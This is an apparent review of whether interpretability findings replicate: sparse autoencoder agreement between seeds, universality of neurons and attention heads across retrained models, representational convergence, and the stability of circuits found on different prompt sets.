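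Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, removed the encoder altogether. Their method searches for the best sparse combination of directions for each activation separately, then updates the directions. Across GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two vision models, the average cosine between seeds was 0.84. That is 17.6% higher than the average of six other types of SAE, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The gain over the best competitor was larger, at 13.3%, for agreement between the latents' values. The search makes training more expensive, and the team has not tested the method on models with billions of parameters. (Training SAEs on text written by the model itself is another proposed remedy, but it changes the data and not the method.)

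### Is agreement evidence of truth?

A strong enough constraint can make any two dictionaries agree. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the same directions every time it is run on the same activations, but few researchers would conclude that those directions are the model's concepts. Similarly, a medical prediction model that gave every patient the same risk would be consistent between hospitals but useless.

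Choi and colleagues' method penalizes similar directions that are active together. Without this penalty, the dictionary for one vision model had a higher cosine similarity between seeds (0.85 instead of 0.78), but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates. Several copies of an easily found direction can all match well with latents in another run, which raises the average without adding any concepts. Agreement scores are therefore hard to interpret without a count of duplicate and dead latents.

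Disagreement isn't proof of failure either. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data built from 80 known directions. The SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreed with each other at only 0.77, because each had 80 more latents than it needed and used them differently. Nelson and colleagues write that poor agreement between runs necessarily means poor recovery of the truth, which holds if the whole dictionary has to be correct, but not if it only has to contain the true directions.

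On artificial data, SAEs that agree more between seeds usually also recover more of the true directions. Across the methods and settings that Choi and colleagues tried, the correlation was 0.90. But they built those data as sparse sums of fixed directions, which is the structure an SAE assumes. If a real model represents some concepts in another form, such as curves, SAEs could agree on directions that approximate those concepts even if none of the directions is a unit the model uses.

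The value of agreement as evidence therefore depends on where it comes from. Pooling selects latents that many SAEs found without being required to agree, so their high reappearance rates are some evidence about the model. A weight penalty or an anchor creates some of the agreement itself. To find out how much, researchers could apply the same constraint to SAEs trained on a model with random weights. If those SAEs agreed just as well, the constraint would be enough to explain the agreement. Pooled latents could still reflect bias from the training setup, because all 96 of Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs were trained on the same text, in the same order and with the same objective, and any bias from these would reappear in every run.

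## Do models trained from different seeds contain the same parts?

Even if every SAE seed produced the same dictionary, that dictionary would describe only one network. A second network with the same architecture, trained on the same text from different random weights, usually performs about as well as the first, but its parts may not correspond to the first network's parts. The universality hypothesis holds that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that if the strongest form of this hypothesis were true, researchers could compile a periodic table of features and recognise its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

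### The same algorithm with different ingredients

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways have the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they share underlying principles, but each model implements them with a somewhat arbitrary choice of features and circuits.

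They tested both versions on networks small enough to analyze completely. Each network received two elements of a group, a and b, and had to output their combination, ab. In a group, combining any two elements gives an element of the group, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, where 9 + 5 = 2. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

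Chughtai and colleagues describe an algorithm that works for any finite group. It uses matrix representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate answer c the logit tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries.

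The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. On a clock, ρ(a) is a rotation by k × a hours for some whole number k, and the logit works out as 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/12). Each k gives a different representation, but several of them lead to the right answer:

| Candidate answer to 9 + 5 | Logit with k = 1 | Logit with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
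| 3 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| 7 | −1.73 | 1.73 |

Networks with k = 1 and k = 5 would both follow the three steps and answer 2. Their features would differ, because the first network turns each hour into a rotation of 30 degrees and the second into one of 150 degrees.

Six representations are available to a network learning the 120 reorderings. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two of the six explained 85% of the variance in the logits. Deleting the ρ(ab) terms of one of these two from the neurons' activity raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. The team then analysed networks for seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each, and found the algorithm in all of them, but the choice of representations varied. Across 50 seeds on the reordering task, two representations appeared most often, three were less common and one never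 appeared. Most networks learned two representations, and some learned more. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that weak universality holds on these tasks but strong universality does not.

The evidence against strong universality is more direct than the evidence for a single algorithm. The ρ(ab) terms accounted for only 8 to 17% of the variance in the neurons' activity, so the claim that every network relies on them rests mainly on the deletion experiments. Which representations the networks learned wasn't completely arbitrary, since they consistently learned the simplest one first and some were much more common than others. Researchers can therefore report how often a finding holds across seeds, much as clinical researchers report the range of a model's AUC across hospitals.

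### Few neurons recur

Language models are too large for this kind of complete analysis, so researchers have mostly compared individual parts. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activity of single MLP neurons on 100 million tokens in five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in seed. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation (its advantage over random mixtures of neurons) was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, although three models are too few to tell.

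A neuron with a close counterpart in one retrained model usually had one in all of them. For universal neurons, the correlation in the best-matching model was on average only 0.105 higher than in the worst-matching one. These neurons also tended to have clear meanings. Many respond to one particular word, and 18 of the 26 letters have neurons that respond to the letter and to tokens beginning with it. Others respond to position in the text, grammatical features such as plurals, or topics. Several universal neurons often respond to nearly the same thing, so there are fewer recurring features than recurring neurons.

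Gurnee and colleagues also found a regularity that doesn't depend on matching neurons one by one. In the second half of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens become steadily more common. Near the end of the model, neurons that lower such probabilities outnumber them. All five seeds showed this pattern, even though about 99% of the neurons had no close counterpart.

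Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, later measured the five GPT-2 small models after 25%, 50% and 75% of training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. At 75% of training, it was 11.3% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cut-off of 0.6.

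Nandan and colleagues also tested how much the models' predictions depend on the universal neurons. Setting these neurons' outputs to zero changed the predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer. Doing the same to the non-universal neurons had little effect, which is surprising because they make up about 95% of the total. The result needs replication before anyone builds on it.

Two models can spread the same directions over their neurons in different ways, so the low share of universal neurons doesn't show that the models have different features. Comparing SAE latents instead would introduce another problem, because the dictionaries are themselves unstable.

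### Attention heads in 1,210 models

Attention heads are larger parts than neurons, and published circuits usually consist of them. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether heads recur across seeds. They trained 1,210 models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations covered every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and two training algorithms, with 50 seeds each. The other two were GPT-2 small trained with each algorithm, with five seeds each.

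The team compared heads by their attention patterns. For a given prompt, a head's pattern is a table of the weights that each token gives to itself and to earlier tokens. Unlike activations, these tables mean the same thing in every model, because their rows and columns are the tokens of the prompt. The stability score takes four steps:

1. Choose one model as the anchor, and calculate the cosine similarity between the pattern of one of its heads and the pattern of a head in the same layer of another model.
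2. Average the similarity over a set of 100 prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in that layer of the other model, and keep the highest average.
4. Average the result over all the other models.

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the end. Other deep configurations had a similar dip, with the least stable layer between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. The dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches across layers raised the scores only slightly. The best match for most heads was still in the same layer, but heads in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

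These scores are hard to interpret without a chance level, because attention patterns can resemble each other for trivial reasons. The first token can attend only to itself, and other early tokens can attend to only a few tokens. A head that always attends to the previous token and a head that spreads its attention evenly have a cosine similarity of 0.68 on a five-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to greater variability in how tokens interact, but a falling chance level would have the same effect.

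The contrast between layers has a similar problem. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a single model and found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another, while those in the middle are the most distinctive. If the heads in a layer are nearly interchangeable, almost any of them will match well with any head in the same layer of another model. The 1.0 in the first layer may therefore overstate how precisely individual heads recur. A match in the middle layers is harder to find, so it is better evidence that a particular head recurs.

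The most practically useful result concerns weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. Bali and colleagues had noticed that layers with larger query weights (the weights that determine what a head looks for) were less stable, so they trained a matching set of models with AdamW, a training algorithm that applies weight decay separately from its other updates. Stability rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLPs, but only a little in shallow models with MLPs. Both sets of models predicted text almost equally well. Two laboratories could therefore train equally good models and reach different conclusions about whether circuits are universal because they used different weight decay settings, even if neither considered the setting important.

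The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, which fits the idea that different sets of heads can add up to similar totals. Bali and colleagues compared heads by the cosine between their attention patterns, but they compared the stream using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks have the same pattern of similarities between inputs and ignores rotations. The two scores are on different scales, so it's unclear how much more stable the stream is.

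Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse each model's predictions became. In deeper layers, the heads that mattered more tended to be less stable, meaning harder to find again in another model, though the correlations were small and noisy. The team warns that medical researchers who find a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease shouldn't treat it as an account of the disease unless the circuit recurs across seeds.

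### When heads appear, and where

Two models could have similar heads but develop them in different places or at different times. According to Trott, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed several circuits in Pythia models during training, including one for subject-verb agreement, and found that they developed along similar lines in models of different sizes. Trott's own experiment also compared seeds, with nine at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token while the model processed English stories.

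In all 36 models, the strongest such head appeared after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The curves of attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and ended with stronger ones. The correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and stay high will correlate strongly. Most of the 16 checkpoints came from the first 1,000 steps, so the experiment couldn't detect small differences in timing after that. Still, the heads appeared at broadly similar times in all the models, which wasn't guaranteed.

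Their positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, these heads tended only loosely towards the middle layers.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split for a more specific task, working out which sense of a word is meant, such as whether "lamb" refers to meat ("marinated lamb") or an animal ("friendly lamb"). They looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word back to the disambiguating word, the one that settles its meaning. They also measured how well the distances between a model's vectors for the ambiguous word predicted people's judgements of how related two uses are. In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, attention to the disambiguating word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and performance also changed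 sharply at similar points. The head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the two experiments may have tracked some of the same heads. In the test sentences, the informative word comes immediately before the ambiguous one. When Rivière and Trott changed the wording to "friendly sort of lamb" in the standard Pythia-14M, the head that had attended most to "friendly" attended mainly to "of" instead, as a previous-token head would. Disabling this head and another in its layer made the standard model worse at the task. In the nine seeds, however, they measured only attention and performance, and did not test whether the heads have the same function.

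Some of the variation between seeds may come from when training stopped. In the standard Pythia-14M, disabling one of the two heads did more damage early in training, and disabling the other did more damage later. He and colleagues found something similar when they searched all 16,384 combinations of each model's 14 most influential heads for the smallest set that carries the IOI answer. At the 95% success rate, the retrained models differed by one head. One language model's set changed by as much between checkpoints in the second half of its own training, going from two heads to three and back to two.

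### Do representations converge as models grow?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' internal representations converge as the models become more capable, even between models trained on images and models trained on text. If so, the variation in small models would matter less for the large ones in use today. Huh and colleagues fed matched images and captions to vision and language models and measured the similarity of the resulting activations. More capable language models had activations more similar to those of the vision models.

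Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that part of this trend comes from the measures. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, and both properties inflate the scores:

- **Width.** For two unrelated networks, the expected CKA score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. In the original type of experiment, with 1,024 image-caption pairs, this ratio reached 8.
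- **Depth.** Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A deeper model offers more pairs of layers, so the best match is higher even by chance.

Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the images, then repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they take the score τ that only 5% of shuffled results exceed and rescale the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), setting negative values to zero. If s is 0.30 and τ is 0.20, the corrected score is 0.125.

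They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For CKA, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, which measures the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The expected share for unrelated models is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever their width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall geometry.

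*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the correction but disputes the conclusion. Mutual nearest neighbours considers only which inputs are close neighbours, whereas CKA covers the whole set of inputs and depends on the distances between them. To separate these two differences, the paper links all the inputs for each model into a single network with the smallest possible total distance (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links that two models share. This measure covers the whole set but ignores the lengths of the links, and it also rose with capability after the correction. When the link lengths also had to agree, the trend flattened for both the tree and nearest neighbours. So models seem to converge on which inputs are related, even beyond close neighbours, but much less on how far apart they are.

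These experiments don't directly answer the question about seeds, because they compared different kinds of models, not retrained copies of one model. Even if two models agreed on every input's neighbours, they could use different heads to compute their representations. The experiments are more useful as a warning about Bali and colleagues' result for the residual stream, which also rests on CKA. That result used 100 prompts and models hundreds of dimensions wide, so part of the stream's apparent stability may come from its width. Recomputing CKA with the prompts shuffled would show how much.

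### From behaviour down to neurons

Retrained models don't fully agree even in their behaviour. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models gave to possible next tokens, using five seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the two models' probabilities for each token. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Agreement rose and fell during training:

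| Training steps | What the models have learned | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing: all tokens are about equally likely | Steady |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | To start using the context | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | To use the context better | Rises slowly, and faster in larger models |

Models of every size made better predictions throughout training, so models can become more accurate while becoming less alike. The smallest models ended training about as different from one another as they had been at the start. Models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They ended up further apart on rare tokens than they had been before training. Models with similar overall accuracy may therefore behave differently on the unusual inputs that an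 auditor might care about most.

The sharp fall in agreement overlaps with the period when Trott's previous-token heads appear. So models trained from different seeds can develop the same kind of head at similar times while their predictions diverge. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that the learning rate was still rising early in training, which may have shaped the phases they found. That learning-rate schedule may also help explain why Trott's heads appeared at such similar times.

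The evidence that models trained from different seeds share an algorithm is strongest in the group networks, where researchers could examine every step, and much weaker in language models. The same kinds of attention head appear at a predictable point in training and at roughly the same depth, but their exact layer can change. Individual neurons recur least, with 1 to 5% matching across seeds under the usual cut-off. A researcher who has found a circuit in one model can reasonably expect to find similar heads in the middle layers of a retrained copy, but will have to locate them again and test whether they have the same function.

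## Does a circuit found on one set of prompts hold on another?

A researcher can search for a circuit in the same model on two sets of prompts and compare the results. This is a milder test than retraining the model, but the circuits often differ. It is harder to establish whether a different circuit means that the model computed its answer differently.

### A circuit as an estimate

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. The search starts by scoring each edge e (a connection between two components) on a single prompt x. The researcher pastes in the edge's activation from a corrupted prompt x′ and records how much the output Y changes, where Y might be the logit difference:

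S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e taken from x′) − Y(x)

The researcher then averages the scores over n prompts:

Ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σᵢ S(e, xᵢ, xᵢ′)

This average estimates μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)], the edge's mean effect over all the prompts the claim is meant to cover. Finally, the researcher keeps only the edges with the largest averages.

This cut-off can turn small differences into different circuits. Suppose a researcher keeps the top three of five edges:

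| Edge | Average in sample 1 | Average in sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Q | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| S | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| T | 0.47 | 0.50 |

No average changes by more than 0.03, but the first circuit contains edges P, Q and R, and the second contains P, S and T. They share one of five edges, so their Jaccard index is 0.20.

The averages move more when each edge's score varies more between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation exactly in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. An average over 100 independent prompts would then have a standard error of about 5% of its value, so edges with similar averages could swap ranks.

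Exact scoring is slow because each of the model's 32,491 edges requires a separate run on every prompt. Many researchers therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates the score by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient, the output's sensitivity to small changes in that activation. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted prompt and the original. With plain EAP, the standard deviation of an edge's score often exceeded the mean, so the averages were at least twice as uncertain.

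### Resampled and paraphrased prompts

Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG to search for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a span of years with a later year. They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by drawing prompts with replacement. In separate experiments they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. Their circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the whole model give different answers.

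| What changed | Overlap (Jaccard), all results | Error, all results | Overlap, matched results | Error, matched results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The published averages aren't directly comparable because the team did not paraphrase the agreement task, where the Llama circuits had errors of 0.74 to 0.80. The matched columns include only the five combinations of model and task with results for all three changes.

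Circuits overlapped least under bootstrapping, even though it seems the mildest change. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to rewording. However, a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size, yet for Llama 3.2 1B on IOI the error was 0.66 with bootstrapping and 0.15 with new datasets. The experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the number or type of prompts, so the table is weak evidence that circuits change less under paraphrasing than under resampling.

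Stability also varied widely between models and tasks. Under bootstrapping, the average overlap was 1.00 for GPT-2 small on agreement, 0.67 for the same model on IOI, and between 0.33 and 0.69 for the Llama models. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of their eight combinations reaches it. But some of these circuits were too inaccurate to describe the model. On IOI, the Llama circuits disagreed with the whole model on about two thirds of prompts, and the ones the team lists for the instruction-following version had between 3 and 12 edges. In a circuit of seven edges, replacing one lowers the Jaccard index to 6/8 = 0.75, which is below the proposed minimum.

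### New samples and new templates

Some of this variation comes from how researchers score edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) points out that EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient, even if the activation changed in only a few steps. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and stays there, while the gradient is 0.2 in the first step and 1.0 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. CEAP gives 0.2 × 1 + 1.0 × 0 = 0.2, which is how much the activation's change moved the output.

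Wu and colleagues tested both methods on the same three tasks in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. For each task they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits found within each template. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. Four samples give only six pairs of circuits to compare, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the result suggests that better scoring can reduce sampling noise.

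Better scoring did not make circuits consistent across templates. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. This may be because the templates require different work from the model. The noun that determines the verb comes last in "The authors that the teacher" but earlier in "The author next to the teachers", where the model has to carry information forward from it. The templates are not ordinary paraphrases, which may be why the overlap was so much lower than the 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found. That figure also excludes the agreement task and comes from circuits averaged over many prompts.

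Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. They also warn that changing a model's behaviour through a circuit could go wrong on unfamiliar wording. In one case, a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt made the model favour singular verbs when they patched it in on another. They hoped that models trained with most of their weights at zero might use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but the overlap between unrelated tasks rose about as much, so the models may have been reusing more of their parts for everything.

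Even when a circuit is faithful on average, it can seem to fail badly on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues think this is mostly harmless. They measure unfaithfulness as

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

where Q is how much the output shifts between the corrupted prompt and the original. If the model's shift is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.60, U is 0.25. If the shifts are 0.01 and 0.21, the gap is still 0.20, but U is 20. In their experiments, the extreme values usually came from prompts on which the whole model barely responded to the change.

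### Variants of one task

A researcher might try to avoid the problem by mixing many kinds of prompt and finding one circuit for all of them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that this can succeed even when the prompts have little in common. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and entity-binding prompts, in which the model reads a list of objects in labelled boxes and has to name the object in one of them. They measured faithfulness in Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where 1 matches the whole model and 0 is no better than an empty circuit:

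| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both. The search had combined two circuits into one, and the faithfulness scores did not reveal this. A high faithfulness score on a varied dataset is therefore poor evidence that the model handles all its prompts the same way.

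Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (two people or three), the syntax (active or passive) or the subject matter (names or single letters). For each variant they found a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They then ran each circuit on related variants and counted a failure if it was less faithful there than the variant's own circuit, by more than the chance variation in the test prompts. They compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

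| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in only 32% of pairs. That figure mostly reflects entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. Every circuit for repeated sequences transferred. Some of the failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 when the model had to recall the eighth item. Other failures may have been small, because any shortfall above the noise threshold counted as a failure.

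Overlap between circuits poorly predicted whether they would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. It was 0.45 when neither circuit transferred, but there were only seven such pairs.

Rai and colleagues propose that, before looking for circuits, researchers cluster prompts by which edges matter on each one. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this mostly separated the two variants without using their labels, though the team specified the number of clusters. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups.

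Circuits can also contain the same heads but use them differently. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a circuit for each IOI prompt from a single run, without a corrupted prompt. Their method identifies signals, the parts of earlier components' outputs that make a head attend where it does. The circuits formed clear clusters. In GPT-2 small the clusters depended mainly on which name came first, and in Pythia-160M on smaller changes in wording. Heads received different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. This fits the earlier finding by Ge and colleagues that swapping Mary and John left the heads the same but changed the features passing through them. The interpretation depends partly on automatic descriptions of the signals, and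 only 63% of the descriptions for GPT-2 small and 50% for Pythia-160M tested better than chance.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Makou and colleagues studied a simpler change, in how common the words are, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their models had to continue a repeated sequence, so the answer after "A B C D … A B C" is D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from fairly rare to very common, and added a control condition that sampled from all four bands according to word frequency. To find circuits, they used ACDC, which removes edges one at a time if doing so barely changes the output. They ran it three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

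| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But most of the variation was between repeated searches on the same kind of prompt. Two circuits from the same band could share few edges and still perform almost equally well on each other's test prompts. If the team had run only one search per band, they might have taken the low overlap in the larger models as evidence of separate circuits for rare and common words.

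The team then tested whether edges found for only one band helped that band more than the others. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. Other bands gained 81 to 97% as much as the band the edges came from. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters. Edges found in all five recovered 71% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Keeping only the edges found every time can therefore discard connections that the computation depends on, because different searches may find different substitutes for the same connection.

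Circuits transferred imperfectly between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in those for more common words. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, circuits also transferred well, but those for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

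These results depend on keeping only the edges the search selected. Many studies also keep every other outgoing edge from the components in the circuit. Keeping those extra edges raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, enough to make an incomplete circuit look nearly faithful.

A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue word, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying and disabling MLPs damaged only the recall, so the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

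The team ran its usual analysis on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The analysis can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. It might miss subtler differences in a large pretrained model, where two mechanisms could share most of their components.

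### One mechanism or several?

Low overlap between circuits fits either explanation, and so does high faithfulness on mixed prompts. Other experiments could tell the explanations apart:

| Experiment | Expected with one mechanism | Expected with several |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on the same kind of prompt | Circuits differ about as much as they do between kinds of prompt | Circuits differ much less than they do between kinds |
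| Run a circuit on the other kind of prompt | It does about as well as a circuit found there | It does clearly worse |
| Disable the parts found for only one kind | Both kinds suffer about equally, or neither does | Mainly that kind suffers |
| Swap activations partway through the computation | The model still finishes correctly | The model often fails |

For word frequency, the first two experiments favour a single mechanism. Makou and colleagues also swapped activations at the final position between prompts, both within and across frequency bands. In models of at least 160M parameters, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time in both cases. This is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than the 94% suggests, because the swaps worked best late in the model (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M). By then the activations may already contain the answer, so the swap would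 succeed however the model had computed it. Swaps at earlier layers and positions would reveal more about how the model reaches the answer.

Rai and colleagues' evidence for several mechanisms is strongest where transfer failed badly. Their noise threshold allows for chance variation in the test prompts, but not for variation between two circuits found on the same variant. Without repeated searches, some of the small failures could be search noise. A fall from 0.93 to 0.27 is unlikely to be, since repeated searches by Makou and colleagues gave circuits with almost equal accuracy.

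The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Replacing common words with rarer ones leaves the copying task unchanged, while adding a third person or asking for the eighth item instead of the first may require extra steps. A circuit is therefore more likely to hold on new prompts if they differ only in vocabulary than if they differ in structure. Even when they differ only in vocabulary, the circuits may still differ in ways ACDC can't detect. As used here, ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions in the prompt together, so it would miss two kinds of prompt using the same edge at different positions. It would also miss the differences in signals that Franco and colleagues found.

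Even on a single kind of prompt, a model might have two independent routes to the answer, each sufficient on its own. According to Rai and colleagues, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) shows that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't distinguish two independent routes from a single redundant route that the search trims in different ways. To tell these apart, researchers would need to disable one circuit completely and test whether the other still works.

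Another test is whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes, as it should if it captures the mechanism. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), the model chose the wrong name on 640 of 60,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 98.9% of the 60,000 prompts but reproduce none of its mistakes.

### What certified circuits guarantee

If some edges come and go with the prompts, one response is to keep only those that don't. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a formal guarantee:

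1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p.
2. Run any circuit search on what remains.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each component.
4. Include a component if it is selected with probability above a threshold τ, exclude it if the probability of leaving it out is above τ, and otherwise abstain. (The team uses a conservative estimate of these probabilities.)

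Components on which the procedure abstains stay out of the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, the decision to include or exclude a component would then be the same for any dataset that differs from the original by at most r additions, deletions or substitutions, where

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. The default for images is p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so r = ⌊0.598 / 0.511⌋ = 1. The guarantee covers a change to one image. The team reports values of r up to 59, but by this formula that requires deleting nearly 99% of the examples each time, which is feasible only with a large dataset.

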